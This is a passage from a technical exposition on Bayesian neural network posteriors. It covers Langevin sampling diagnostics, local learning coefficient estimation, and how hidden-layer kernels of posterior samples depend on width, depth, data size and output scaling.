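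Extra units add a continuous symmetry because several units can replace one, each with the same direction but a fraction c of its squared norm. Rügamer shows that, with p inputs and plenty of data, the fractions follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter (p + 1)/2. With five inputs and four such units, each fraction has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.12. A chain can move along this family of solutions, but another chain may have divided its units among the directions differently, which inflates R-hat on the weights even after the predictions agree. In Rügamer's experiment, removing the between-chain variance due to this symmetry gave a value that tracked convergence better, but comparing predictions is simpler because the correction requires knowing which units share a direction.

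If separate modes are only reordered copies, a sampler can miss most of them without harming predictions. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues argue along these lines in *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks* that the localised behaviour of samplers is not inherently a disadvantage. The reason to run several chains is to find modes that represent different functions. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) used up to 10,000 chains and 10 million draws on small regression problems. The chains stayed in distinct modes in small networks, but in larger ones the distributions of single weights merged into smooth shapes much like the prior. The predictive score levelled off after roughly 10 to 20 chains for both a fully connected and a convolutional network. That is a reasonable number to aim for, although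 the chains may still have missed a mode even when the score has stopped improving.

The chain is also less likely to get stuck for lack of a gradient in a wide network. In a ReLU network with one input and no biases, every hidden unit can be off for positive inputs, and the likelihood then has no gradient at those inputs. Kobialka and colleagues put the probability of this at 2^(−N) for N hidden units with symmetric weights, which is 3% for five units and about one in a million for twenty.

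### When weight-space sampling is function-space sampling

These results raise the question of whether the symmetries slow convergence of the function itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *On Equivalences between Weight and Function-Space Langevin Dynamics*, show that in some models they do not. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the model is linear in its weights, J is constant, and when the weights follow the Langevin equation the outputs f follow one too:

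df = ½ JJᵀ ∇_f log p(f | X, Y) dt + (JJᵀ)^(1/2) dW

Directions in weight space that do not affect f do not appear in this equation, so adding redundant weights slows convergence only if it changes JJᵀ.

For nonlinear models, the proof requires each function to correspond to exactly one weight setting. A correspondence that is one-to-one only locally is enough if the prior densities are constant and JJᵀ is the same at all weight settings that give the same function. Wang and colleagues also treat a simplified network, Σ sin(θ_i x), with fixed output weights, positive θ_i and a symmetric prior that vanishes quickly enough at zero. When two of the θ_i swap order, the function changes exactly as if the chain had bounced off the boundary between the two orderings, so the N! equivalent weight settings cause no problem.

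An ordinary network under the width-scaled prior does not meet these conditions. In whitened coordinates, JJᵀ in the one-example network is 0.13 at the MAP estimate and about 2 at a typical draw, although both compute the same function. How fast the function changes therefore depends on the hidden weights, so no equation in f alone can describe its motion.

Simulations by Wang and colleagues suggest that the conclusion may also hold in cases the proof does not cover. They ran Metropolis-corrected Langevin sampling on one-dimensional regression with three or seven training points and hidden widths from 20 to 500. The distribution over functions approached the posterior at a similar rate at every width. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the data sets were tiny and they had made the step size inversely proportional to the width so that the function would move at a similar speed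 at each width.

### Temperature diagnostics

R-hat compares chains with one another, so it cannot reveal an error that they all share, such as noise of the wrong size. For that one needs a quantity whose posterior mean is known in advance. Let U be the negative log posterior. At temperature T the chain should sample from a density proportional to e^(−U/T), and integration by parts shows that the average of θ_j ∂U/∂θ_j is then T for every weight. Averaging over all d weights gives the configurational temperature:

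T_conf = (1/d) Σ_j θ_j ∂U/∂θ_j

Under the posterior, the mean should be 1. If the posterior is roughly Gaussian and centred on zero, the value from a single draw has a standard deviation of √(2/d), or 0.0014 for a million weights, so a 1% error is easy to see.

At the MAP estimate the gradient is zero, so T_conf is zero too. For the chain in the table, T_conf is 0.13 after 1,000 steps, 0.66 after 10,000 and 0.99 after 50,000. Minibatch noise raises T_conf, which is 3.6 on a standard Gaussian with ε = 0.1 and gradient noise of variance 100. The gradient used to compute T_conf can come from a minibatch, but it needs to be a fresh one, because the draw is correlated with the minibatch that produced it.

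It is worth computing T_conf for each layer, since an error in a small output layer disappears in an average over the whole network. For ReLU networks without biases, Kobialka and colleagues prove a related identity that does not even need the gradient. If layer ℓ has d_ℓ weights with prior variance s_ℓ², then under the posterior

E‖W_ℓ‖²/s_ℓ² − d_ℓ

is the same for every layer. At the MAP estimate, by contrast, the scaled norms ‖W_ℓ‖²/s_ℓ² are themselves equal. Suppose that a hidden layer has 512 × 512 weights and the output layer has 512 × 10. Their scaled norms should differ by 257,024 on average under the posterior, and by zero at the MAP estimate. In the one-example network both layers have N weights, so there the identity cannot distinguish the two.

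Samplers with momentum also have a kinetic temperature. With unit masses, this is the mean squared momentum per weight, and it should also be 1. If the step size is h, the friction is c and the gradient noise has variance V, the kinetic temperature is approximately 1 + hV/(2c) for small steps. With h = 0.01, c = 1 and V = 100 it is about 1.5, so the minibatch noise is heating the chain. But momenta settle much faster than weights, so a chain can have the correct kinetic temperature while it is still close to the MAP estimate. Plain Langevin sampling has no momentum, so only the configurational temperature can be checked. Neither temperature can be used to detect a mode that the chain has missed.

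### Removing the data, and other exact cases

Another test is to run the same program without the likelihood term, so that the target is the prior, whose statistics are known. In whitened coordinates each weight should have mean 0 and variance 1, apart from a small step-size error, and in a linear network each hidden kernel should average to the input kernel. A chain that starts with all weights at zero, the mode of the prior, has an average squared weight of 1 − e^(−εt) after t steps. It needs about 5/ε steps to come within 1% of the correct value, which is also a sensible minimum number of steps to discard from the start of a real run.

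This test is good for finding a missing factor of n in the noise or a prior with the wrong variance in one layer. It does not check the likelihood gradient or the minibatches, so the program should also sample a posterior with a known answer. The one-example network with very low noise is convenient because the recurrence for the noise-free case gives the mean and variance of K_1.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the squared-error loss of a linear network with L + 1 weight matrices is a polynomial of degree 2(L + 1) in the weights. With at least one hidden layer, the gradient grows faster than linearly far from the solutions. Standard convergence guarantees for SGLD do not cover such growth, and plain Langevin steps can diverge at any fixed step size. A run that stays finite is not evidence that these guarantees apply.

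### Chains tied to one trained network

Some researchers deliberately keep a chain near one trained network θ₀, usually to estimate the local learning coefficient λ. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within δ of the minimum shrinks roughly as δ^λ. If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, λ is d/2. Directions that leave the loss unchanged lower λ. In the one-example network, only one of the 2N directions at a solution changes the output, so λ is ½ at any width.

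To estimate λ, a Langevin chain samples from a density proportional to

exp( −(n/T) ℒ(θ) − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖² )

where ℒ is the average loss per example and γ is the strength of the tie. The estimate is n/T times the amount by which the average loss over the draws exceeds the loss at θ₀. The usual temperature is T = log n, or 10.8 for 50,000 examples. The target thus differs from the posterior in its temperature and in having a Gaussian around θ₀ instead of the prior. Even a perfectly converged chain describes a neighbourhood of θ₀, and neither its spread nor its average kernel is an estimate for the whole posterior.

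The strength of the tie also changes the answer. If the loss is quadratic near θ₀ with curvatures μ_i, a formula in Ji and colleagues' paper gives the expected estimate as

½ Σ_i a_i / (a_i + γ), where a_i = nμ_i/T

A direction counts fully only if a_i is much larger than γ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that estimates for one trained model varied log-linearly with γ at each of several step sizes, and concludes that estimates are comparable only when the settings are held constant.

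Keeping the settings constant is not enough if θ₀ is not at a minimum. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) shows that for a loss with constant slope g and no curvature, the estimate is −(n/T)²‖g‖²/γ, a negative number that depends on the slope and the tie. An alternative estimate uses the variance of the loss over the draws, but evaluating the loss on minibatches adds to that variance. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the added variance made up 77.5% of the measured variance at epoch 40. Cai removes it by evaluating each draw on several fresh minibatches and subtracting the variance between them.

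Hitchcock and Hoogland tested sensitivity to the step size on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which λ is known exactly. At the step sizes where SGLD's average error was near zero, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. A version that rescales each weight's step by its recent gradients (RMSProp) was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. On a small language model, that version clearly failed when the step was too large, whereas SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates with no obvious warning.

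Many users still choose these settings by eye. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) judges convergence primarily from plots of the loss. For one set of models it uses γ = 1, a step size of 10⁻⁶ and 200 steps. Over those steps the noise moves each weight by about 0.014, while the tie alone would allow a standard deviation of 1, so the chain stays near θ₀ because the run is short, not because of the tie. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) starts better, by narrowing the range of settings to match known values of λ in a deep linear network. But for its main results it then picks the settings whose results best match retraining the network without one example, which is the effect the method is meant to predict.

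Ji and colleagues ran 48 chains on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, using the standard settings of tie strength γ = 100, step size ε = 10⁻⁵ and 160 steps. A tie of this strength takes about 2/(εγ) = 2,000 steps to have its full effect. By the end, the typical weight had moved about three times its usual magnitude, and every chain had left the region in which the model's predictions stay the same. Nearly all the estimates of λ were negative, although the true coefficient cannot be. Limiting the movement to 5% of the weights' usual magnitude would take γ ≈ 700,000, and at that strength the gradient of the loss is negligible, so the chain samples a distribution set by the tie alone.

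They also repeated some runs with the same random noise but without the loss gradient. In an earlier, more weakly tied setting, the full model's loss rose from 1.4 to 10.6 with the gradient and to 11.6 without it, so most of the rise came from the noise. Anyone who reports a local estimate should run this control, which takes little compute. Convergence tests cannot replace it. When Ji and colleagues instead sampled single components with a Crank–Nicolson method and a narrow Gaussian around θ₀, the chains that met their R-hat and sample-size thresholds were mostly still sampling that Gaussian, and the data had little influence.

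## Reading the kernels of posterior samples

When a Langevin chain starts at the MAP estimate of the one-example network, its noise raises K_1 from 0.063 to about 1. Aitchison used this effect to find where the hidden kernels of a deep linear network settle.

### What the noise does to a hidden kernel

Aitchison follows a layer's whitened activations V, which are standard Gaussians under the prior. The whitened kernel

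R = (1/N) V Vᵀ

measures the layer's kernel relative to the kernel of the layer below. If R is the identity matrix, the layer passes on the kernel it received.

Under Langevin sampling V changes by ½ ∇log π dt + dΞ, where each entry of Ξ is an independent Brownian motion. The product V Vᵀ then changes for three reasons: the gradient, the cross terms V dΞᵀ and dΞ Vᵀ, and the squared noise dΞ dΞᵀ. The cross terms average to zero. The squared noise does not, because each of the N columns contributes I dt on average. Dividing the total by N leaves I dt at any width:

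E[dR] = (1/2N) (∇log π Vᵀ + V ∇log πᵀ) dt + I dt

The diagonal entries of a kernel are means of squares, so independent noise in a thousand units adds approximately its variance to them, even though the noise itself averages to nearly zero. In one step of size ε = 0.01 from the MAP estimate of the one-example network at N = 1000, the squared noise adds 0.01 to K_1, give or take 0.0005. The cross terms add a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.0016. Over many steps, these random amounts largely cancel, while the additions of 0.01 accumulate.

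The drift I dt is also what the volume term would produce. Suppose we remove the noise and add (N/2) log|R| to the log posterior. The gradient of this term with respect to V is N (V Vᵀ)⁻¹ V, and half of it enters the update. The resulting change in R is

(1/N) (½ N I + ½ N I) dt = I dt

Noiseless gradient ascent on the log posterior plus the volume term therefore moves the kernel as Langevin sampling does on average.

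With the prior alone, the gradient is −V and the average kernel follows

dR/dt = I − R

In a one-example chain, a kernel R that starts at 0.063 reaches 1 − 0.937 e^(−3) ≈ 0.95 at time 3. Without the noise, the equation is dR/dt = −R, so the kernel falls to 0.003 by time 3 and continues towards zero. At a step size of 0.001, reaching time 3 takes 3,000 steps. Yang and colleagues used this step size with ten parallel chains, also in whitened coordinates.

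The equation for the average kernel under the prior is exact at any width, because its right-hand side is linear in R. With data, the gradient depends nonlinearly on the kernel, so Aitchison evaluates the drift at the average kernel instead of averaging the drift over all kernels. These expected dynamics become exact as N goes to infinity with the number of examples held fixed.

### The deep linear solution

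Including the volume term in every layer, and averaging over the output weights, gives the objective

Σ_{ℓ=1}^{L+1} (N_ℓ/2) [ log|K_{ℓ−1}⁻¹ K_ℓ| − Tr(K_{ℓ−1}⁻¹ K_ℓ) ]

Setting the derivative with respect to K_ℓ to zero and multiplying by K_ℓ gives

N_{ℓ+1} (K_{ℓ+1} K_ℓ⁻¹ − I) = N_ℓ (K_ℓ K_{ℓ−1}⁻¹ − I)

For the MAP estimate, the product N_ℓ K_ℓ K_{ℓ−1}⁻¹ is the same in every layer, so a wide layer shrinks the kernel it receives from the previous layer. For posterior samples, the width N_ℓ instead multiplies the difference between K_ℓ K_{ℓ−1}⁻¹ and the identity, so a wide layer leaves the kernel nearly unchanged.

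If all hidden layers have width N, each multiplies the kernel by the same matrix Q = K_1 K_0⁻¹, and the output layer multiplies it by I + (N/D)(Q − I). Together these factors must lead from the input kernel to the output kernel:

K_{L+1} K_0⁻¹ = (I + (N/D)(Q − I)) Q^L

Q has no general closed form, but along a shared eigenvector this is an equation for one number, which a root finder can solve. The table uses the earlier example, which has three hidden layers, an input kernel eigenvalue of 1 and an output kernel eigenvalue of 16.

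| N/D | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.52 | 6.35 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.36 |
| 10,000 | 1.001 | 1.003 | 1.004 |
| 100, MAP estimate | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

When N is much smaller than D, Q = (K_{L+1} K_0⁻¹)^(1/L), and the last hidden kernel equals the output kernel. The inverses also require N to be at least n, so this case applies only when there are far more outputs than training examples. An example would be a network trained on fifty images to reconstruct thousands of pixels per image.

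When N = D, the exponent becomes 1/(L+1) and the solution is the same as for the MAP estimate. This is because the log-determinants of neighbouring layers cancel when the widths are equal, leaving only the traces that the MAP estimate minimises.

When N is much larger than D, any fixed departure of Q from the identity would make the factor N/D explode. So Q tends to the identity and every hidden kernel returns to the input kernel. A classifier with ten classes and a thousand units per layer has N/D = 100, so this is the ordinary case. Expanding the equation for large N/D shows how fast the return is:

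K_ℓ ≈ K_0 + (ℓD/N) (K_{L+1} − K_0)

The last hidden kernel thus covers a fraction LD/N of the distance from the input kernel to the output kernel.

The one-example network, whose posterior is known exactly, allows a check on the expected dynamics:

| N | MAP estimate | Sampling formula | Exact posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 0.632 | 1.226 | 1.260 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 1.029 | 1.030 |
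| 1000 | 0.063 | 1.003 | 1.003 |

The formula is already within 3% at a width of ten. At N = D = 1 it agrees with the MAP estimate, but both are well below the posterior mean. The two formulas can therefore agree at N = D without either describing the average draw from a narrow network.

### Kernel variance under the prior

The same limit follows from the prior alone. Let w_i be the vector of weights into hidden unit i. The first hidden kernel of a linear network is

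K_1 = X [ (1/N) Σ w_i w_iᵀ ] Xᵀ

The bracket is an average of N independent matrices, each with mean I/N_0. It converges to I/N_0 by the law of large numbers, so K_1 converges to K_0. The same argument applies to each later layer in turn. A posterior can only reweight the kernels that the prior produces. In the limit the prior produces only one, so the posterior has the same kernel.

At finite width the kernel varies from one prior draw to the next. Given the kernel J of the layer below, the entries of K_ℓ have covariance

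Cov(K_ij, K_kl) = (1/N) (J_ik J_jl + J_il J_jk)

Each layer adds about the same amount, so the variance is proportional to depth divided by width. Aitchison gives the variance as (L + 1)/N times the bracket with J = K_0, counting the output layer as one more layer of width N. For the last hidden kernel, the factor is L/N.

Aitchison checked this on 10,000 networks drawn from the prior, with up to 16 layers and widths including 64 and 1,024. The approximation requires the depth to be much smaller than the width. For a single input with K_0 = 1, the exact variance after m layers is (1 + 2/N)^m − 1. With 16 layers of 1,024 units, the exact variance is 0.0317 and the approximate variance is 0.0313. With 16 layers of 64 units, they are 0.64 and 0.50.

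The kernel's variance also depends on the architecture. A locally connected network is like a convolutional one but has separate weights at each image position, so its kernel averages over more independent weights. In Aitchison's simulations, its kernel variance fell as the image grew, while that of a convolutional network stayed constant if the input had spatial structure. Aitchison suggests this is one reason locally connected networks perform much like infinitely wide ones.

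The prior variance also predicts how far the data can move the kernel. To first order, the posterior mean of a quantity shifts by its prior covariance with the log likelihood. The gradient of the log likelihood with respect to K_L, evaluated at K_0, is

(D/2) (K_0⁻¹ K_{L+1} K_0⁻¹ − K_0⁻¹)

Multiplying this by the prior covariance of K_L gives (LD/N)(K_{L+1} − K_0), the same shift as in the deep linear solution. In this view, fluctuations of the kernel produce its adaptation to the data. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) develops this view for networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of examples.

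The shift is often too small to see in a few draws. In the one-example network at N = 1000, K_1 has a standard deviation of 0.045 across posterior draws, while its mean differs from the prior mean by only 0.003. Reducing the standard error to half that difference would take about 900 independent draws, so a chain may be sampling correctly even if it shows no kernel movement at this width.

### When the data set grows with the network

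So far the number of examples has been fixed, and the ratio D/N seemed to decide everything. But K_{L+1} K_0⁻¹ also depends on n. With one output it has a single nonzero eigenvalue, yᵀ K_0⁻¹ y. Write this as nν, where

ν = yᵀ K_0⁻¹ y / n

The number ν is the average squared target after whitening with the input kernel. It is about 1 if the targets have the size expected under the prior, and it is 4 in the one-example network. At a fixed ν, the eigenvalue grows in proportion to n, so a large data set can change the kernel of a wide network even if the network has only one output.

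*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2023) solves the one-output case exactly for any depth, width and data set, assuming no noise and no more examples than input dimensions. A linear network computes θᵀx for some vector θ, and the training data determine the part of θ that lies in the span of the training inputs. The rest of θ has a uniformly random direction, so only the distribution of its length remains to be found. The paper expresses this distribution through Meijer G-functions, a family of special functions, and then simplifies the result for large networks.

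For a fixed number of hidden layers, with n and N growing in proportion, their result under the width-scaled prior can be written as

ν = (1 + (N/n)(q − 1)) q^L

The predictive variance for inputs orthogonal to the training data is q^L times its value at infinite width. This is Aitchison's equation with n in place of D. In his version, D outputs act on each direction of the kernel separately, whereas here all n targets act on a single factor, q^L, that rescales the whole kernel.

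For N = 1000 and ν = 4 the equation gives:

| Examples n | Hidden layers L | Ln/N | Variance factor q^L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.23 |
| 1000 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 1000 | 10 | 10 | 3.53 |

Hanin and Zlokapa call Ln/N the effective depth of the posterior. They prove that, for a given ν, it alone determines the variance factor when L and n are both large but much smaller than N. Ten times as many layers therefore have almost the same effect on the factor as ten times as many examples. As the effective depth grows, the factor tends to ν, so the network learns the scale of the targets from the data without any change to its prior.

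Multiplying every layer's prior variance by ν^(1/(L+1)) maximises the evidence, and with this change a shallow network can reach the same posterior. With one hidden layer and ν = 4, this doubles the variances. Under the unadjusted prior, the evidence increases with effective depth, and networks whose depth is proportional to their width already have the limiting posterior.

#### The hidden kernel and the renormalised kernel

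The factor q^L belongs to the renormalised kernel, which describes the outputs after one integrates over the weights. The kernel computed from a sample's activations moves differently. With one hidden layer and one output, its movement can be measured by

m = yᵀ K_0⁻¹ K_1 K_0⁻¹ y / (yᵀ K_0⁻¹ y)

which is the size of the whitened hidden kernel in the direction of the targets. Under the prior, m has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/N). Splitting the Wishart distribution of K_1 into the target direction and the others gives the exact posterior mean of m, which is the posterior mean of q plus (n − 1)/N. In every other direction the mean is (N − 1)/N, so the hidden kernel barely changes there.

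With N = 1000 and ν = 4 again, m averages 1.33 for 100 examples. This is seven standard deviations above 1, so a single posterior draw is enough to see the movement. Aitchison's formula gives 1.31. For 1,000 examples, the exact value is 3.00 and the formula gives 2.56, so the expected dynamics understate the movement when the number of examples is comparable to the width.

If ν = 1, q is close to 1 and the renormalised kernel does not change, but with n = N the hidden kernel still doubles in the target direction. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes the finite-width Bayesian results as rescalings of the kernel that do not rotate or reweight feature directions. This is true of the renormalised kernel in a network with one output, but not of the hidden kernels of posterior samples, which do change shape.

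### Nonlinear networks of comparable width and data size

Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, extended the calculation to nonlinear networks, again with n and N growing in proportion. For one hidden layer, they find that the infinite-width NNGP kernel is multiplied by a single number. Without noise this number is

q = ½ [ 1 − α + √((1 − α)² + 4αν) ], with α = n/N

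This solves the linear equation above for L = 1, except that ν is computed from the NNGP kernel instead of the input kernel. The ratio of data to width therefore determines how far the kernel's scale can move. The scale rises if ν is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

The derivation replaces certain weighted sums of activations with Gaussian variables. Pacelli and colleagues conjecture that this replacement is exact in the limit for networks with one hidden layer, and a generalised central limit theorem supports the conjecture. For deeper networks, they also neglect correlations between units in the same layer, so those results are approximate. The theory covers only networks that can fit the training data perfectly.

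The experiments used Langevin sampling on two binary regression tasks, telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10 and zeros from ones in a set of handwritten digits. The test loss rose with width when ν was below 1 and fell when ν was above 1, as the theory predicts.

Their sampler used a learning rate η and a temperature T of 0.001 each. They left the prior unscaled, so T plays the role of the noise variance σ². Each update multiplies the gradient of the loss by η and adds noise of variance 2Tη, so the step size in the convention used here is ε = 2Tη = 0.000002. They report that the chains needed 100,000 to a million steps to settle, and they averaged the test loss over 450 weight settings taken 10,000 steps apart.

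The steps are so small that a squared weight with unit prior variance takes about 1/ε = 500,000 of them to cover two thirds of the distance to its equilibrium value. A chain that starts from a prior draw is already near equilibrium, but 100,000 steps would be too few for one that starts at the MAP estimate. The 4.5 million steps of sampling give only about two independent draws of any single weight that the data leave undetermined. The test loss can still be accurate because it averages over many weights. Weights with a tighter prior also reach equilibrium faster, and some of the experiments used much tighter priors.

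Pacelli and colleagues also solved their equations for deep ReLU networks and found that each layer's scale factor approaches 1 at around thirty layers. They take this as a sign that very deep networks return to a fixed kernel. A single layer's factor is not enough to tell whether they do, because the factors of all the layers multiply in a ReLU network. In the linear equation, for example, q also tends to 1 as depth grows, but q^L tends to ν.

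#### A Wishart description of deep networks

Baglioni and colleagues treat several nonlinear layers by assuming that the fluctuations of their kernels have the Wishart form that is exact in linear networks. Each hidden layer then contributes one number q_ℓ, which has mean 1 and variance 2/N under the prior. The product of these numbers multiplies the NNGP kernel. They find the posterior values by minimising

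Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ − log q_ℓ) + (1/N) log|I + K/σ²| + (1/N) yᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

where K is the rescaled kernel. Without noise and with equal widths, the minimum satisfies the same equation as the deep linear network, with ν computed from the NNGP kernel. Depth, data size and width thus enter in the same way as before, and the activation function matters only through ν.

The first term of the objective penalizes moving q_ℓ away from 1. A Gaussian approximation to this penalty would be inaccurate, because the posterior value is usually far in the tail of the prior. With one hidden layer, N = 1000, n = 100 and ν = 4, q is 1.23, five prior standard deviations above its prior mean. Ordinary prior draws are almost never that large, so Baglioni and colleagues sampled from a series of distributions tilted towards the tails and combined the results. The Wishart form was close to the measured distribution for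 networks with the smooth, S-shaped error function as activation. The deviations were larger for ReLU networks, and they grew with depth for both activations.

They compared the predicted losses with those of posterior samples from networks with 200 units per layer. On handwritten digits, Langevin sampling and the No-U-Turn Sampler both agreed closely with the theory, which accounted for 99.3% of the variation in training loss and 99.9% in test loss. Discrepancies appeared when the depth and the data set were both large. Beyond five hidden layers, they also found metastability, where a chain can stay in one part of the posterior for a long time before moving to another. At such depths, a kernel averaged over one chain may describe only the part of the posterior that the chain visited.

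With D outputs, a D by D matrix replaces each number q_ℓ, so the network can rescale different combinations of outputs by different amounts. In convolutional networks, the rows and columns of the matrix correspond to image positions, so the data can change how much each pair of positions contributes to the kernel.

### Very deep networks with shaped activations

In an ordinary nonlinear network, the effects of the activation function accumulate over the layers, and the kernel degenerates when depth grows with width. *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (Hanin and Jiang, 2026) avoids this by making each layer's activation function φ closer to linear as the network grows. For smooth φ, the activation becomes sφ(x/s), with s proportional to √(N/n). The nonlinearity's effect is then of the same order as the kernel's random fluctuations.

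They describe how the kernel changes from layer to layer in a prior draw as a diffusion, with a steady drift from the activation function and noise from the finite width. When time is scaled so that the noise has a comparable effect for any large n, the diffusion stops at τ = Ln/N. This is the effective depth of linear networks, so depth and data size are interchangeable here too.

For small τ and no noise in the targets, Hanin and Jiang prove that the predictive distribution is that of a kernel method whose features depend on the training data. The predictive mean is the same as for the infinitely wide shaped network. The part of a new input's features that is orthogonal to the training features is multiplied by

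1 + ½ (ν − 1) τ

with ν computed from the input kernel. The variance therefore changes by a factor of about 1 + (ν − 1)τ, which is also what the linear equation gives for small effective depth. To first order, then, the nonlinearity changes which fixed kernel the network starts from, and the adaptation to the data is the same as in a linear network. The equivalence holds for predictions but not for the evidence.

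Judged by the evidence, a kernel's ability to move is also not always an advantage. To this order, greater effective depth never lowers the evidence in linear networks, but it can in networks with an activation function. For example, if the training inputs are orthogonal with unit norm and half the targets are 1 and half −1, then ν = 1 and the linear contribution vanishes. For leaky ReLU activations, which have different slopes for positive and negative inputs, the remaining contribution is negative, so the evidence falls as the network gets deeper.

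Hanin and Jiang let depth and width go to infinity with n fixed, then let n grow. They expect the order of these limits not to matter but do not prove it. The expansion also requires a small τ and fewer examples than input dimensions. Neither condition holds for a network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units trained on 50,000 small colour photographs, which has τ = 500 and 3,072 input dimensions.

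## Choosing how likelihood, outputs and temperature scale with width

The gap between the MAP kernel and the kernels of posterior samples depends on how the rest of the model changes as the network widens. The comparisons so far held the targets, noise variance and output scale fixed at every width. Many recent theories of feature learning use other scalings, and under some of them feature learning persists in the posterior however wide the network is.

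### Three scalings of the one-example network

With negligible noise and N = 1000, K_1 in the one-example network is 0.063 at the MAP estimate and averages 1.003 over the posterior. We call the scaling used here the standard scaling.

Now keep the width-scaled prior but divide the output by √N. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, describe this as the mean-field scaling, because the output becomes an average over hidden units whose priors do not depend on the width. (The same phrase also names approximations that treat weights or units as independent, which have nothing to do with the scale of the output.)

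Under the prior, the divided output has a standard deviation of 1/√N, so at N = 1000 the target of 2 lies 63 standard deviations from zero. Even a little noise would then explain the target more easily than the network could. With a noise variance of 0.01, the posterior mean output is about 0.19 and the MAP output is zero. The likelihood therefore has to get stronger in proportion to N, which means dividing the noise variance by N. If f is the output before the division, the log likelihood becomes

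−(N/2σ²) (y − f/√N)² = −(1/2σ²) (√N y − f)²

So the two changes together are equivalent to keeping the standard network and multiplying its target by √N.

With negligible noise again, the penalties at the MAP estimate are N K_1/2 and N y²/(2K_1), which gives K_1 = |y| = 2 at every width. The posterior of K_1 also includes the volume term. To leading order in N, its log density is

(N/2) [ log K_1 − K_1 − y²/K_1 ]

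Setting the derivative to zero gives K_1² − K_1 − y² = 0, so K_1 = (1 + √17)/2 ≈ 2.56.

Another option is to leave the output undivided but give the network N outputs, each with its own output weights and the same target of 2. The penalties are the same as under the mean-field scaling, so the MAP value is again 2. The posterior differs because averaging over N sets of output weights contributes a factor of K_1^(−N/2). This factor cancels the volume term almost exactly, and the posterior mean at N = 1000 is 2.0005.

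| Scaling | MAP, N = 10 | Posterior mean, N = 10 | MAP, N = 1000 | Posterior mean, N = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.632 | 1.260 | 0.063 | 1.003 |
| Mean-field, likelihood strengthened by N | 2.00 | 2.55 | 2.00 | 2.56 |
| N copied outputs | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under the mean-field scaling, the MAP value stays at about 78% of the posterior mean as the network widens. But the posterior narrows, so at N = 1000 the MAP value is ten standard deviations below that mean. The gap also grows with depth. With three hidden layers, the last hidden kernel is 2.83 at the MAP estimate and 5.34 under the posterior.

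The output scale causes the feature learning here, not the stronger likelihood. Under the standard scaling, the posterior mean is only 1.003 even when the likelihood has no noise.

With copied outputs, the MAP estimate and the posterior agree only on the training kernel. If a second input is zero in every training example, the data don't constrain the weights on that input, so they are zero at the MAP estimate and keep their prior distribution in the posterior. For a new example that uses only this input, the diagonal entry of the hidden kernel is therefore zero at the MAP estimate and about 1 in a posterior draw.

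### Copied labels and the deep kernel machine

Yang and colleagues introduced copied outputs to obtain an infinite-width limit in which hidden kernels still depend on the targets. If the model has to predict N copies of the labels, its log likelihood grows in proportion to N, as the log prior over kernels already does, so the prior no longer dominates the likelihood. They call this limit the Bayesian representation learning limit.

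Each copied label has its own output weights, and averaging over these weights raises the whole density p(Y | K_L), including its determinant factor, to the power N. Repeating training examples only reduces the effective noise, because the repeated examples share one set of output weights.

In this limit, the posterior over the hidden kernels concentrates on the kernels that maximise

log p(Y | K_L) − Σ_{ℓ=1}^{L} ν_ℓ KL( N(0, K_ℓ) ‖ N(0, k(K_{ℓ−1})) )

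Yang and colleagues call this the deep kernel machine objective. The function k turns one layer's kernel into the covariance of the next layer's activations, and in a linear network it leaves the kernel unchanged. The number ν_ℓ is the width of layer ℓ divided by the number of copies. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For two Gaussians with mean zero and covariances K and J, it is

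½ [ Tr(J⁻¹K) − log|J⁻¹K| − n ]

The trace is the penalty from the weight prior and the log-determinant is the volume term. The log likelihood is higher when the last hidden kernel explains the targets better, and each divergence penalises changes that a layer makes to the kernel it receives.

For a linear network without noise, maximising this objective gives the earlier equation for the kernels of posterior samples, with the copies counted as outputs. With five hidden units for every copied output, the one-example network has K_1 = 1.38 under the posterior and 0.89 at the MAP estimate. Copying labels preserves feature learning at any fixed ratio of hidden units to outputs, but the MAP kernel matches the posterior kernel only when the ratio is one.

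The limit also describes individual hidden units. In a deep Gaussian process, each unit's vector of activations on the training examples is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K_ℓ. With one copied output per hidden unit, each hidden weight in the one-example network is a draw from N(0, 2). Learning has increased the variance of these weights from 1 to 2, but each weight is still random.

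The posterior concentrates on a single set of kernels only if the objective has a unique global maximum. Yang and colleagues prove that it does for linear models. For nonlinear models, they started the optimisation from very different points and found the same maximum each time.

#### The Langevin check

Yang and colleagues compared these kernels with Langevin samples from finite deep Gaussian processes. They ran the ten chains mentioned earlier on 50 data points from each of several small regression data sets, with one or two hidden layers. To give the data a strong effect, they set ν to 5, which at a width of 1,024 means about 205 copies of the labels. The sampled kernels got closer to the predicted ones as the width grew, and in most cases the match was good from a width of about 128.

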